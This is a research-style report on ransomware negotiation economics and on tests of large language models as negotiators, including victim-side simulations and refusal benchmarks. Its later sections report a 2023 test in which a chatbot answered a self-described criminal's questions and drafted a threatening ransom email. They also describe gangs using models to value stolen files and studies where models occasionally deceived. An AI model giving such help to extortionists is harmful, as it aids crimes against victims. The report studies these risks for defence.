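# Large language models in ransomware negotiation and extortion: tests of chatbot behaviour, provider rules and misuse

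## How ransom negotiations work and what a chatbot could be asked to do

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. Data extortion means demanding payment for not publishing stolen data, whether or not the attacker also encrypts files. Double extortion combines encryption with a threat to publish. In all these crimes, the two sides usually negotiate payment in writing, in a chat window or by email. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write these messages for either side. They can also read stolen documents, play the attacker in an exercise, or assess an offer.

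Until about 2016, most ransomware attackers asked a fixed price, and the sums were small, according to *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025). One study it cites traced about $16 million from 19,750 likely victims, or some $850 each. The average payment reported by one professional negotiator then rose from about $6,000 in the third quarter of 2018 to $1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025. Most intrusions still begin with stolen credentials, so Meurs and colleagues look to the negotiation rather than the malware for the cause of the rise.

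### Who takes part

Much of the trade runs as ransomware-as-a-service, in which developers supply tools and a negotiation site to attackers, called affiliates, for a share of the ransom. The security company Forescout found that affiliates of LockBit, for years one of the largest such groups, ran their own negotiations and owed the group a commission. *Inside LockBit* (2025) traced the ransom in two cases. A small part went immediately to long-lived Bitcoin addresses that presumably belonged to the group, and the rest moved to large exchange addresses, probably on its way to the affiliate.

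Other groups divide the work more. In Help Net Security's *Ransomware negotiation tactics have turned into a business process* (2026), the threat analyst Dave Ross describes groups with separate researchers, negotiators and staff who apply public pressure. These groups can also buy language skills, data review and legal analysis from other criminals. Black Basta, a gang that shut down in 2025 after taking at least $107 million, relied heavily on internal performance assessments when sharing out ransoms, according to CyberScoop.

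On the victim's side, executives make the decisions, often with several advisers. An incident response firm investigates the intrusion, helps restore systems and may supply a negotiator to write the messages. The attacker may not know who is writing them. Lawyers check whether sanctions forbid a payment and whom the company must notify about the stolen data. An insurer may cover part of the ransom and the revenue lost to the outage, and insurance tends to bring a response firm into the case.

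### From first contact to payment or refusal

The attacker usually leaves a note with instructions to make contact by email, through a messaging service or through a portal on the anonymising Tor network. Attackers then commonly decrypt two or three unimportant files free of charge as proof, according to Intel 471's *Ransomware negotiations* (2026). A successful test shows that the attacker holds a working key, but it does not guarantee that the key will restore a whole network quickly or completely.

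Gangs commonly open by demanding between 1% and 5% of the victim's annual revenue, and sometimes a higher share from small organisations. To set the figure, they look up the victim's revenue, annual reports, headcount and sometimes insurance cover. The opening demand also serves as an anchor, a number against which the victim will judge later offers. A victim who first faced a demand for two million may be relieved by an offer of 800,000, regardless of what the attacker would have accepted at the start.

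*Ransomware Negotiations Mirror Aggressive Sales Tactics* (Underhill, 2026) reports on a Nord Security study of leaked chats between attackers and victims. Attackers threatened to publish stolen data in 76.8% of negotiations, threatened to go to the media in 43.5% and pressed a deadline in nearly 42%. Some sold decryption, deletion of the data and a report on the victim's security weaknesses as separate items. Victims asked for test files, said they could not afford the ransom, and stalled to give technicians more time to check the backups and look for intruders still inside the network. TechRadar noted of the same study that deadlines are often bluffs, and Intel 471 found that attackers frequently extend them. Most negotiations last from several days to a week or two. They end when the victim pays and receives a decryption key, or refuses to pay, in which case the attacker may post the data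 on a leak site.

The messages follow this course closely. In *Preliminary Insights in the Language of Extortion in Ransomware Dialogues*, Cerutti, Giacomin and colleagues studied Ransomchats, a public collection of anonymised negotiation transcripts. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label each message by the writer's action (informing, instructing, promising or threatening, bargaining, or managing the conversation) and by the kind of argument, then reviewed the labels by hand. They divided each conversation into twenty equal parts to compare short and long chats.

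The first three parts of the conversation are mostly instructions, disclosures, courtesies and attempts by each side to appear credible. Bargaining messages become more frequent from the fourth part on and are the most common kind in the middle of the conversation. Appeals to fairness also peak then, with the attacker calling the price proportionate and the victim calling it ruinous. In roughly the last quarter, the two sides return to factual messages, such as confirmations and technical updates. Cerutti and colleagues leave measuring the agreement between several labelling models to future work, so small differences in their curves deserve little trust. The overall order is still clear enough that a language model can imitate this kind of writing from examples. The larger gangs, such as Conti, REvil and Hive, used such similar mixtures of messages that the mixture alone could not identify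 them.

### The pricing paradox

Unlike shoppers, ransomware victims appear more likely to pay as the price goes up, and Meurs and colleagues set out to explain why. They merged police files with an incident response firm's cases, covering 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2023. They also added the length, prices and outcomes of 237 leaked negotiation transcripts from 23 ransomware groups. In the merged cases, victims paid more often after a high opening demand followed by a discount than after a low fixed demand. They were especially unlikely to pay fixed demands below €10,000.

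Their explanation is a filter with six stages:

1. The attacker decides whether to bargain at all.
2. The victim decides whether to answer.
3. The attacker offers a discount or declines to.
4. The attacker settles how large the discount will be.
5. The victim pays or refuses.
6. After payment, the attacker keeps the bargain or asks for more.

Some cases end before the attacker names a final price. An automated attack with a small fixed price never gets past the first stage, and many of its victims can easily absorb the harm. A victim with working backups often drops out at the second. Those who remain tend to have higher revenue, professional help and no easy way to recover, so they would be more likely to pay at almost any price. In the leaked chats, after controlling for the number of messages, a higher opening demand went with a lower chance of payment, just as shoppers are less likely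 to buy at a higher price.

Meurs and colleagues also suggest that a high opening demand makes the eventual discount feel like a fair deal. This is conjecture, because they analysed the numbers in the chats but not the content. It fits their finding that the offer of a discount predicted payment, but the size of the discount did not.

Fully restorable backups mattered more than any bargaining move. Victims who had them were much less likely to negotiate or pay, while partial or damaged backups helped no more than having none. Involving a response firm made negotiation and a discount more likely but had no detectable effect on the discount's size. Insurance had no detectable effect on whether victims paid, though insured victims received smaller discounts.

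According to figures from Meurs and colleagues, the number of messages was the strongest predictor of both a discount and a payment in the leaked chats.

| Messages exchanged | Chats | Attacker gave a discount | Median discount | Victim paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 43 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11–25 | 44 | 22.7% | 23.3% | 4.5% |
| 26–50 | 65 | 46.2% | 42.0% | 20.0% |
| 51–100 | 63 | 73.0% | 58.3% | 44.4% |
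| Over 100 | 22 | 86.4% | 65.8% | 45.5% |

Writing more messages does not necessarily win a better price. A victim who intends to pay has more to write about, including test files, payment instructions and problems with the decryption key. In the police and response-firm cases, where the researchers measured length in days, victims in longer negotiations paid less often. Many messages in a short time probably mean the two sides are working towards a deal, while a slow exchange probably means stalling or deadlock.

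Of the 481 victims, 119 (24.7%) paid, and the attackers mostly kept to the deal. Three of those who paid never received a key, eight received one that worked late or only in part, and at least nine faced a further demand. One organisation paid about €10,000 and then learned that the attacker was charging per server, which brought the total to about €1.3 million. It refused to pay more and spent between €2.5 million and €3.5 million on recovery.

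A victim who pays for a decryption key can test whether it works, but one who pays for stolen data to be deleted cannot check that it was. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) recounts that when police took over LockBit's systems in February 2024, they found data that the gang had promised to delete in return for payment. The low rate of broken promises in the 2019–2023 cases is therefore good evidence that gangs supply working keys, but rather poor evidence that they delete stolen files.

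### How often victims pay, and how much

NordStellar's *Free report*, the Nord Security study behind the figures on pressure tactics above, covered 246 leaked negotiation transcripts from 2020 to 2026. It found that 25.6% of the negotiations, or about 63, ended in payment, at a median discount of 57%. News reports repeated both percentages in 2026. The median covers only the negotiations that ended in payment, so it does not show what attackers offered the three-quarters of victims who did not pay, and a victim cannot count on a 57% discount.

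In the same study, nearly 73% of the victims negotiated without a professional. According to Underhill, the median discount was 62.5% for victims who had one and 46.2% for the rest. These Nord Security figures are not adjusted for the kind of victim that hires a negotiator or for the opening demand such a victim faces. Meurs and colleagues did adjust for such differences, using older cases, and found that response firms do not affect the size of discounts. It is still unclear how much a professional's bargaining skill helps.

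Transcript studies also share much of their material. ransomware.live's *Negotiation Analytics*, a running tally of leaked chats, contained 278 negotiations, of which 27.7% ended in a confirmed payment. It supplied the transcripts for the six-stage study, and Ransomchats contains the same 23 groups plus one more, so agreement between these sources is weak confirmation. Results can also differ for the same chats. Both ransomware.live and Meurs and colleagues list 20 negotiations with the gang REvil, but the tally counts 45% as paid and the paper 35%, presumably because a chat can end before anyone mentions that the money has arrived. Leaked chats are not a fair sample of all chats either, because gangs published many of them and have more reason to expose a victim who refused to pay than one who paid.

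Professional negotiating firms see a different set of cases. Coveware, owned by the software company Veeam, reports each quarter what share of its clients paid. In the second quarter of 2026 that share was 19%, the lowest on record, and 15% where the attacker had only stolen data, according to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026). Both rates edged up in the third quarter, though nearly 80% of incidents still ended without a payment, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). An earlier Veeam report shows the yearly average falling from 77.25% to 24% over seven years. GuidePoint Security, another negotiating firm, had 29 cases in the third quarter, and just under 21% of those clients, or about six, paid, according to Hinton's *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (2026).

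A survey by the security vendor Sophos (2026) found a much higher payment rate of 48% among organisations whose data attackers had encrypted. This excludes organisations that stopped the attack before encryption and those that only had data stolen. Both groups have less reason to pay, so a payment rate depends on which victims it covers.

Amounts vary even more. The median payment among Coveware's clients rose from $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026 to $400,000 in the third, while the average fell from $1.88 million to $1.03 million. A few large payments by law firms had raised the earlier average. GuidePoint's few paying clients paid an average of $321,000. In the Sophos survey, the median payment was $769,000 and the median demand was $698,000. The median payment can be higher than the median demand because it covers only victims who paid. Of those, 51% paid less than the attacker had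 demanded.

### What it is worth to know the victim

Gangs study a victim's financial accounts because the most profitable ransom to demand differs from one victim to the next. A simple calculation shows how much they can gain from this information.

In a simple model of a ransom demand, the attacker faces one of two equally likely kinds of victim. One would pay at most $100,000 and the other at most $500,000, and these limits are called their reservation prices. The attacker names one price and never lowers it, and the victim pays if the price is within its limit. Victims trust the attacker to keep the bargain, and the attacker has no costs and cares only about average takings.

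Suppose half of victims will pay up to $100,000 and the other half up to $500,000. An attacker who cannot tell them apart should consider only those two prices. At $100,000 everyone pays, so the average is $100,000 per victim. At $500,000 only half pay, so the average is ½ × $500,000 = $250,000. The attacker therefore demands $500,000 and accepts that half will refuse. An attacker who can tell them apart asks each victim for its limit. Every victim then pays, and the average is ½ × $100,000 + ½ × $500,000 = $300,000.

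All of the extra $50,000 comes from victims with the lower limit, who would otherwise have refused to pay. If instead only one victim in ten had the higher limit, an attacker without information would make the most by asking everyone for $100,000. With information, the average payment would rise to $140,000, and the victims with the higher limit would pay the whole increase because the attacker could now identify them.

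The most a victim will pay depends partly on what the attacker took. Hinton reported that GuidePoint attributed average payments of about $600,000 per victim in 2026 to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data without encrypting it. GuidePoint could not confirm any payments from another gang's campaign, which named about 71 victims. That gang took mostly engineering files and product specifications, which bring less regulatory pressure than customers' personal data.

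Real victims make counteroffers, and an outage costs them money every day. *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) models both. The attacker and the victim take turns naming a price, and each turn takes a fixed amount of time. Recovering the files is worth *v* at the start and less after each turn, because some of the damage it would have prevented has already happened. The attacker has a lowest payment worth accepting, and the talks end once the remaining value drops below it.

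The model is solved by working backwards from the last round, when the attacker can demand all that recovery is still worth. One round earlier, the victim can offer that same sum, and the attacker accepts because, in this model, they neither lose nor gain by waiting. In the round before that, the attacker can ask for a little more, because a victim who agrees then avoids another round of losses. Repeating this reasoning back to the first round gives a single price. If each side knows the other's limit, the attacker asks for that price at once and the victim accepts it.

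When the attacker's floor is close to zero and losses build up slowly, the price comes to about half of *v*. Zhang and colleagues also treat the case in which the loss is fixed and does not grow with time, which seems closer to a threat to publish stolen files. There the two sides split the difference:

ransom = (victim's limit + attacker's floor) ÷ 2

Suppose the attacker in the earlier example will accept no less than $50,000. The victims now pay $75,000 and $275,000, an average of $175,000, compared with $300,000 when a fully informed attacker set a fixed price. Being able to make counteroffers therefore saves victims a lot of money, provided the attacker cannot credibly refuse to negotiate.

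Quick agreement depends on each side knowing the other's limit. When the limits are private, a victim who could pay $500,000 benefits from appearing able to pay only $100,000, and an attacker who suspects this benefits from holding out while the outage continues. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a victim should immediately accept any opening demand below half of *v*, and otherwise choose at random between a low and a high counteroffer, with odds set so that the attacker gains nothing by bluffing. They also designed a protocol in which both sides enter their limits in encrypted form and learn only the resulting price. The guarantees are fragile because they assume that the attacker always decrypts after payment and, for the protocol, that both limits come from the same known range, with every value equally likely.

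The assumption that each side knows the other's limit is partly realistic, because both sides can estimate it. An attacker can estimate the most a victim would pay from published accounts or from financial records in the stolen files, and a victim's advisers can infer the least a gang would accept from its earlier cases. NCC Group, a security company that studied real negotiations, concluded that knowing their victims' finances gives gangs an advantage but does not leave victims powerless.

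### Five requests to a chatbot

Someone in or near such a negotiation could ask a chatbot for help in five main ways.

- **Drafting a reply.** A victim pastes in the attacker's latest message and wants an answer, perhaps one that asks for a test file, buys two days or offers a lower sum.
- **Advice on paying.** A victim asks whether to pay and how much. A useful answer would take in the state of the backups, the cost of the outage, sanctions law and the gang's record. Whether victims ought to pay at all is a separate dispute.
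- **Simulating an attacker.** A trainer wants the chatbot to play the extortionist so that executives can rehearse before they face a real one.
- **Drafting a demand.** Someone wants an opening demand, or a later message that raises the pressure.
- **Valuing stolen files.** Someone has a mass of another organisation's documents and wants to know which would do the most damage if published, or what they reveal about its ability to pay. Gangs have begun to use models for this.

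Victim-side assistance helps the organisation under extortion, or those who advise or train it, and includes drafting a reply, advising on payment and simulating an attacker. Attacker-side assistance helps the extortionist and includes drafting a demand and valuing stolen files. The difference depends on who is asking, which a chatbot usually cannot check. A convincing message from a simulated attacker would also be convincing in a real attack. A company whose files have just been stolen needs to know which are sensitive before it can notify customers and regulators, and finding out involves much the same reading as an extortionist would do to value them. Knowledge and tools that serve both defence and crime in this way are called dual-use.

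All five requests come from people, which makes them different from tests of whether models will resort to blackmail on their own initiative.

The uplift a model gives attackers is how much more they achieve with it than with the other tools they already have. A gang with its own negotiators, old chats to copy from and a hired translator may gain only speed from a chatbot that writes good English. A lone attacker with none of these could gain more, and Veeam classed 17% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026 as the work of individuals or very small groups.

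## Simulated negotiations: ChatGPT, Claude and the victim's side

A 2023 preprint by Kumamoto, Yoshida and Fujima, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ransomware Negotiation*, compared OpenAI's ChatGPT with Anthropic's Claude in simulated ransom talks. Zhang and colleagues cite it among the few academic studies of ransom negotiation strategy. Cerutti and colleagues cite another preprint by the same three researchers, on using ChatGPT to analyse ransomware messages.

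### The 2023 comparison

The simulations covered attacks that encrypt files and attacks that steal data. Kumamoto and colleagues looked at how well each chatbot understood complicated language, formed a negotiating strategy and adapted to different scenarios. They credit the models with accurate replies, adaptability and resistance to psychological manipulation. They also report hallucinations (unrealistic or inaccurate replies) and conclude that people should supervise any use of chatbots in a real ransom negotiation.

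The preprint's abstract discusses the two chatbots together, without ranking them or giving scores. It does not state the model versions, the number of simulations, who played the attacker or who judged the replies, and it mentions no professional negotiator. The model version matters, for example, because in 2023 "ChatGPT" could mean either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-4 was the better negotiator in other tests.

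"Accuracy" is also hard to define here. A judge can check whether a reply gets the facts of the scenario right, but judging whether it was wise to ask for a discount on the second day requires knowing what a real attacker would have done next. A simulated attacker does only what its author or model makes it do.

Resistance to manipulation is even harder to interpret, because a chatbot has nothing at stake when an attacker threatens it. In a simulation, resistance can only mean that the model's replies stay much the same as the attacker's messages become more menacing. A researcher could measure this by running the same case twice, changing only the attacker's tone, and comparing the model's offers. A model that refused every demand would pass this test but give bad advice to a hospital that could not restore its systems without paying.

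The hallucinations are probably the finding that matters most in practice. An invented fact could mislead the victim, for example about whether a gang's decryption keys usually work. It could also end up in a message to the attacker, who may be able to use the stolen files to disprove a false claim about the company's finances.

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. Cerutti and colleagues reviewed empirical work on ransom negotiation in 2026 and listed only three studies: two ChatGPT preprints from 2023 and a 2022 paper on psychological pressure. The comparison therefore shows early interest in the idea but is a poor guide to what either company's current models would do.

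### Models as ordinary negotiators

Researchers have tested models much more thoroughly in ordinary bargaining over the price of goods than in ransomware negotiation. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), by Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, introduced NegotiationArena, an open-source framework in which models argue freely but finish with a measurable result, such as a price. The paper compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, and GPT-4 was the best negotiator overall.

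In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) had six 2024 models play 1,737 rounds of a buying and selling game against each other. The seller had spent 40 units of an invented currency to make an item, and the buyer could pay at most 60. Each side knew only its own limit, much like a gang and its victim, and they had ten turns to agree. The seller won if the price was above 50, and the buyer won if it was below 50. A price of exactly 50, or no deal, was a draw.

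Buyers won 53.5% of the rounds and sellers 41.0%. The average price was 41.4 when the buyer won and 59.5 when the seller won, so on average the winner took nearly all of the 20 units between the two limits.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in both roles, winning 68% of its rounds as seller and 66% as buyer. OpenAI's GPT-4o won 64% as seller and 50% as buyer. GPT-4 Turbo, which scored well on standard tests of knowledge and coding, won 48% as buyer but only 8% as seller. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sold at an average price of 40.07, which left it almost no profit. In early 2024 an OpenAI model had come out ahead of Anthropic's. Here the order was reversed, so such rankings can go out of date within one generation of models.

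Jeon and colleagues also told each model to adopt one of six personalities, or gave it none.

| Personality | Won as seller | Won as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 65% | 63% |
| Cunning | 64% | 62% |
| Selfish | 51% | 55% |
| Desperate | 44% | 61% |
| None | 33% | 48% |
| Cooperative | 16% | 42% |
| Altruistic | 15% | 44% |

These instructions made nearly as much difference as the choice of model, so the result of comparing two chatbots can depend on how the researcher words the prompt. This is another reason to want the prompts behind the 2023 results.

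The buyer's position is the closest to a ransomware victim's. Buyers who exaggerated their need won 61% of the time, compared with 48% for buyers with no assigned personality. Real victims often plead that they cannot afford the ransom, but a gang that has copied their financial records can often check that claim, while the sellers in the game could not check a buyer's story.

### Leverage, delay and the habit of agreeing

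Later tests gave conflicting results on how well the models negotiate. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) adapted cases from MBA negotiation courses and had models negotiate against themselves, each other and people. A leading model did at least as well as trained business students. Extra support for reasoning about the other side's intentions helped the weaker models a lot but the leading ones little.

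*LLM Rationalis?* reports worse results. It compared human negotiators with four leading models, and six of its scenarios gave one side more power than the other. People adapted to the situation and worked out the other side's position. The models made extreme opening offers within the range where a deal was possible and pursued fixed targets regardless of their leverage. They varied their strategies little and occasionally used deception. More capable models did not negotiate better.

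Both results may be right, because a model could score well on average in business cases and still be bad at noticing a change in leverage. That weakness is the more worrying result for ransom talks, where a victim's position can change overnight if technicians restore a backup or discover that the stolen files include medical records. A negotiator who keeps working towards the same figure will pay too much or misjudge the danger.

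*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) also found that models lacked strategic depth. Its benchmark has nine settings, including deception and monopoly. The monopoly setting is fairly similar to a ransom negotiation, since only the attacker has the decryption key. The models improved substantially when given feedback on how much each side was gaining, both in the prompt and through further training.

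Developers can also train a model to bargain. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes a procedure for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the original developer's supervision. Models first bargain against each other to produce thousands of practice negotiations. The researchers train a model on a filtered set of these, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results according to fixed rules. Tests of off-the-shelf chatbots may therefore understate what a specially trained model could do for an attacker or a victim.

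Delay costs most ransomware victims money. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measured the cost of delay in a different setting, with models bargaining over supply contracts. Pairs of models reached a deal in 98.9% of cases but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for a calculated benchmark of perfectly rational bargainers. The models' deals captured 95.4% of the possible gains before deducting the cost of delay, but only 66.2% afterwards, compared with 96.4% for the benchmark.

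The size of that loss depends on the experiment's penalty for each round, so it does not predict losses from a slow ransom negotiation. Some victims also want delay because they are still testing their backups. The study found that more capable models captured more of the gains and were less likely to accept deals that left them worse off. This contradicts the claim in *LLM Rationalis?* that more capable models do not bargain better, perhaps because the two studies used different tasks.

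Models reached a deal in almost every supply-chain negotiation, and at most 5.5% of the buying and selling games ended without one. In those settings a deal can leave both sides better off, so reaching one is usually a success. But only about a quarter of the leaked ransom negotiations in the transcript studies ended in payment. For a victim with good backups, ending the talks without a deal may be the best result, and relying on a model with a strong tendency to settle would be dangerous.

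Walking away is also riskier under coercion. A buyer who rejects a price is no worse off than before the talks began, but a ransomware victim who refuses to pay may have its files published, because the attacker can add to the harm it has already caused. Results about haggling over a price apply reasonably well to the middle of a ransom negotiation, when both sides are trading figures, but are little help in deciding whether to pay at all.

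### How models respond to threats

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, directly tested how models respond to threats. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 short scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In each, someone threatens a person or business, and the model decides whether to give in. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an expensive directory listing or face damaging rumours. They collected 20 answers per scenario from each of several models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

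They wanted to test a defence called a surrogate goal. The owner of an AI agent makes it care as much about preventing some harmless act as about preventing a real harm that would cost the threatener the same amount. For example, the restaurant owner's agent might care as much about stopping the company from burning $100 of its own money as about stopping it from spending $100 on rumours. The company can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way. If the agent refuses and the company carries out the threat, the restaurant is unharmed.

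The best method overall used three separate prompts. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then translated any such threat into the ordinary one, and then answered the translated version without seeing the original. Further training on examples worked about as well for getting the model to answer both kinds of threat the same way, but it had more side effects. Explaining the idea in a single prompt worked much worse.

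A ransomware gang seems unlikely to go along with this. It would have to believe that the victim's agent really cared about the harmless act, and the gang has often already encrypted the files by the time it makes contact.

In the preliminary tests, whose results are more useful for ransom negotiations, some models seemed never to give in to threats. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. A pointless threat was something like threatening to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the target gave up a campaign. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that models see few pointless threats in their training text, where people who make threats usually have reason to think they will work.

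A ransomware victim constantly has to judge whether the attacker will carry out a threat or is bluffing, especially about deadlines. A model that always pays or always refuses would be little help with this, because it treats all threats alike.

The experiment cannot show how often a chatbot would recommend paying a ransom. After preliminary tests, the researchers rewrote their prompts to make the answers more varied and to discourage giving in to pointless threats, so the rates they then measured reflect the new prompts as well as the models. The models were also old by the time the paper appeared in April 2026, and each scenario called for a single decision, with no chance to bargain.

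### Talking to real suspected criminals

These experiments all used invented situations, but Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game*, put a model in contact with real people they suspected of crime. Their system, LURE, searched the messaging service Telegram for accounts selling sexual video chats, a trade that criminals also use for fraud and blackmail. GPT-4 then posed as a casual customer and tried to learn the prices and payment details. A person reviewed every conversation before messages went out, which limited the size of the study.

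The researchers contacted 120 accounts and confirmed that 53 offered illicit services. Thirty of the 53 disclosed a way to pay, eight broke off the conversation and 15 never replied. Yao and colleagues count the 30 as cases in which the model passed for a human, a success rate of 56.6%. Excluding the 15 that never replied would raise the rate to 79% (30 of 38).

Neither percentage is a good measure of detection. A seller who suspects a bot may send payment details anyway, in case money arrives, and one who stops replying may just have lost interest. None of the eight who broke off said they had recognised a bot. The conversations were also short, with a median of three rounds before the other side disengaged.

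Yao and colleagues expect the method to work against romance scams, phishing and investment fraud, and they hope that large numbers of decoys will waste criminals' time. Ransom talks would be a much harder test. The sellers wanted to give customers their payment details, and they charged only 100 to 680 yuan. A gang expecting hundreds of thousands of dollars has more reason to check whom it is talking to, and it may be able to compare the messages with the victim's own emails. LURE is good evidence that a supervised model can play a part in a brief chat with a stranger, though only weak evidence that it could keep this up with an extortionist for two weeks.

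### The negotiators' case against chatbots

Professional negotiators also warn victims against wasting an attacker's time. In *Don't Respond to Ransomware Attackers With AI, Experts Say*, Jackson (2025) reported advice from Moty Cristal and Guy Segal of Sygnia, an incident response firm that negotiates with ransomware gangs. An attacker who feels disrespected or strung along may use a hidden way back into the network to encrypt more files or wipe them. Negotiators therefore try to stay approachable, avoid negative language and never say outright that the victim will not pay. Cristal argues that AI is usually not sensitive enough to human emotion to manage this, and that its replies could make the situation worse.

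Negotiators also use the conversation to try to find out what the attackers took, how they got in, whether they are likely to return and what they would settle for. Cristal says some attackers will take less than they first asked because they just need the money.

The tests only partly support the argument about tone. The personality results show that a model's manner depends heavily on its instructions, and a prompt can include a rule against refusing outright. A frightened executive who asks for a reply without such instructions may get one that refuses outright. Sygnia's rules are therefore a stronger argument against using a chatbot without expert advice than against using one at all.

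Jeon and colleagues' results do not show that a victim should be aggressive, although they seem to clash with the advice to be approachable. Competitive and cunning buyers did best and cooperative buyers did worst, but each personality combined a manner of speaking with a degree of willingness to concede, and a negotiator can be polite while conceding very little. The sellers in the game also could not retaliate.

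LURE is the closest thing to a test of gathering information. Its model got 30 sellers to disclose payment details, but sellers have good reason to share those. An attacker has less reason to explain how it broke in, and some gangs charge for that information.

The victim must also keep some information to itself, above all the most it would pay. A chatbot that writes the victim's replies may need to know this limit to judge an offer, and could then reveal it by accident. Jeon and colleagues gave each model its own limit but scored only the outcome and the price, so their results do not show how often a model revealed its limit.

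Sygnia has a commercial interest in the question, because victims who rely on chatbots may not hire negotiators. Its representatives cited their experience but no measurements, and the evidence on whether professionals win larger discounts is mixed. Professionals may still prevent disasters that average discounts don't reflect, such as a second attack by an angry gang.

Sygnia also assumes in some of its reasoning that a person is negotiating for the attackers. Negotiators at GuidePoint likewise appeal to the human they are talking to, according to IT Brew's *Ransomware actors pitch automated chatbots* (2025). But the same article quotes an adviser at the security company Optiv who had seen a few attackers automate their side, and Axios' *Ransomware gangs experiment with AI* (2025) describes one gang, Global Group, that sent victims to a chatbot. Sympathy and rapport would presumably have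 less effect on a chatbot, at least until a person took over.

Josh Taylor, an analyst at the security vendor Fortra, instead recommends in *Hackers are using AI bots to scale ransomware negotiations* that defenders respond to attackers' automation by combining AI tools with human judgment. LURE worked roughly this way, with a person reviewing what the model wrote. Sygnia's objections apply much more strongly to a victim who pastes a chatbot's answer into the attacker's chat without reading it.

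## Controlled tests of whether chatbots help the extortionist

### Fourteen questions to one chatbot

In 2023 a lawyer asked a chatbot 14 questions about ransomware, posing as a criminal who wanted to plan an attack and collect the money. The chatbot did not refuse any of them. It defined ransomware and explained how attacks work, where people without technical skills find the tools, and how developers and affiliates share a ransom.

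The last two questions dealt with extortion itself. One asked how criminals increase the pressure on victims who will not pay. The chatbot listed several common tactics, then advised victims not to pay and to contact the authorities. The other asked for a sample email with a deadline and a threat to leak data. The chatbot wrote a complete message with blanks for the names and the amount, and added no warning. The lawyer thought a criminal could use it after filling in the blanks.

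The list of tactics would have given an attacker almost nothing new, since security companies publish the same ones. A finished email would save more work, mainly for a beginner with no old ones to copy. The request included no reason for wanting the email, so it could equally have come from a security trainer.

The study's design is weak. The lawyer preferred an experiment to expert interviews because others could easily repeat it, but he withheld the chatbot's name to avoid advertising it, which makes an exact repeat impossible. He accepted that the chatbot might answer differently another time, but thought this a minor problem because people's answers vary too. Researchers who interview people deal with that variation by interviewing several of them, but he tested only one chatbot and reported one answer to each question.

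He also had no control, such as putting the same questions to a search engine or asking volunteers to find the answers with and without the chatbot. Most of the 14 questions ask for facts that a textbook on computer crime would contain. He was the only judge of the answers, and he accepted the chatbot's statement that victims usually pay the developers, who then pass on the affiliate's share. LockBit's commissions show that this is not true of every group.

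The lawyer concluded that chatbots may enable people with very limited technical skills to carry out complex ransomware attacks. His experiment cannot support this, because nobody tried to use the answers. It does show that at least one chatbot in 2023 would write a threatening ransom email when asked directly.

### How a refusal benchmark works

In a refusal benchmark, researchers write or collect harmful requests, send each one to many models and pass the answers to a grader, usually another language model following written instructions. The grader either marks whether each answer is a refusal or scores how much harmful help it contains. The researchers then report a refusal rate, a harm rate or both.

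The refusal rate and the harm rate can give quite different impressions. Suppose a model receives 100 requests for help with extortion. It declines 50, gives a vague answer to 20 and a usable answer to 30. Its refusal rate is 50%. Its harm rate is 30% if the researchers count only the usable answers, and 50% if they also count the vague ones. If they exclude the refusals from the total, those harm rates rise to 60% and 100%.

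*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tests models that can use outside tools. A grader scores each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counts as harmful. A 3 can include material that is merely related to the request, so the paper also gives results with a cut-off of 4, which covers only explicitly prohibited content. The choice of grader made little difference, as the overall harm rate was 78% with GPT-4o and 79% with a Gemini model. Small samples were a bigger problem. Mistral-7B had a harm rate of 100%, but this was based on only 23 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%.

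Graders also need rules for answers that fall between refusing and helping. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100 and includes blackmail letters among its examples. Ready-to-use harmful material scores 80 to 100, even if the model adds a disclaimer or presents it as fiction. An answer with only some usable content scores 40 to 65. A model that declines to write a threat but offers a letter without one scores 15, because a letter without a threat is not blackmail.

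That last rule works for a single letter but would be misleading once a ransom negotiation turns to price. A polite counteroffer from the attacker might contain no threat and still help extract the money, but a grader that looked for threats would give it a low score.

Test results can also depend on how researchers access the model. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), a Canadian research centre, audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI and distinguished the consumer apps from the same companies' APIs, which let other software use their models. An API usually has fewer safeguards than the app, so the results of an API test may not match what someone using the app would see.

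### Where extortion appears in the benchmarks

*HarmBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark, has seven broad categories of harm. Extortion and blackmail are one type of behaviour within "illegal activities", alongside fraud, theft, human trafficking and violent crime. Malware falls under cybercrime, and misuse of private data under general harm. A ransomware case can involve all three categories, so a model's score in any one is a poor guide to how it would respond to an extortionist.

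*LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 630 questions about 76 types of crime, based on definitions in California law and the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have drawn on. Most of the earlier benchmarks it lists include five to 13 types. The questions cover how someone would prepare a crime, where and when it might happen, and how its effects could spread.

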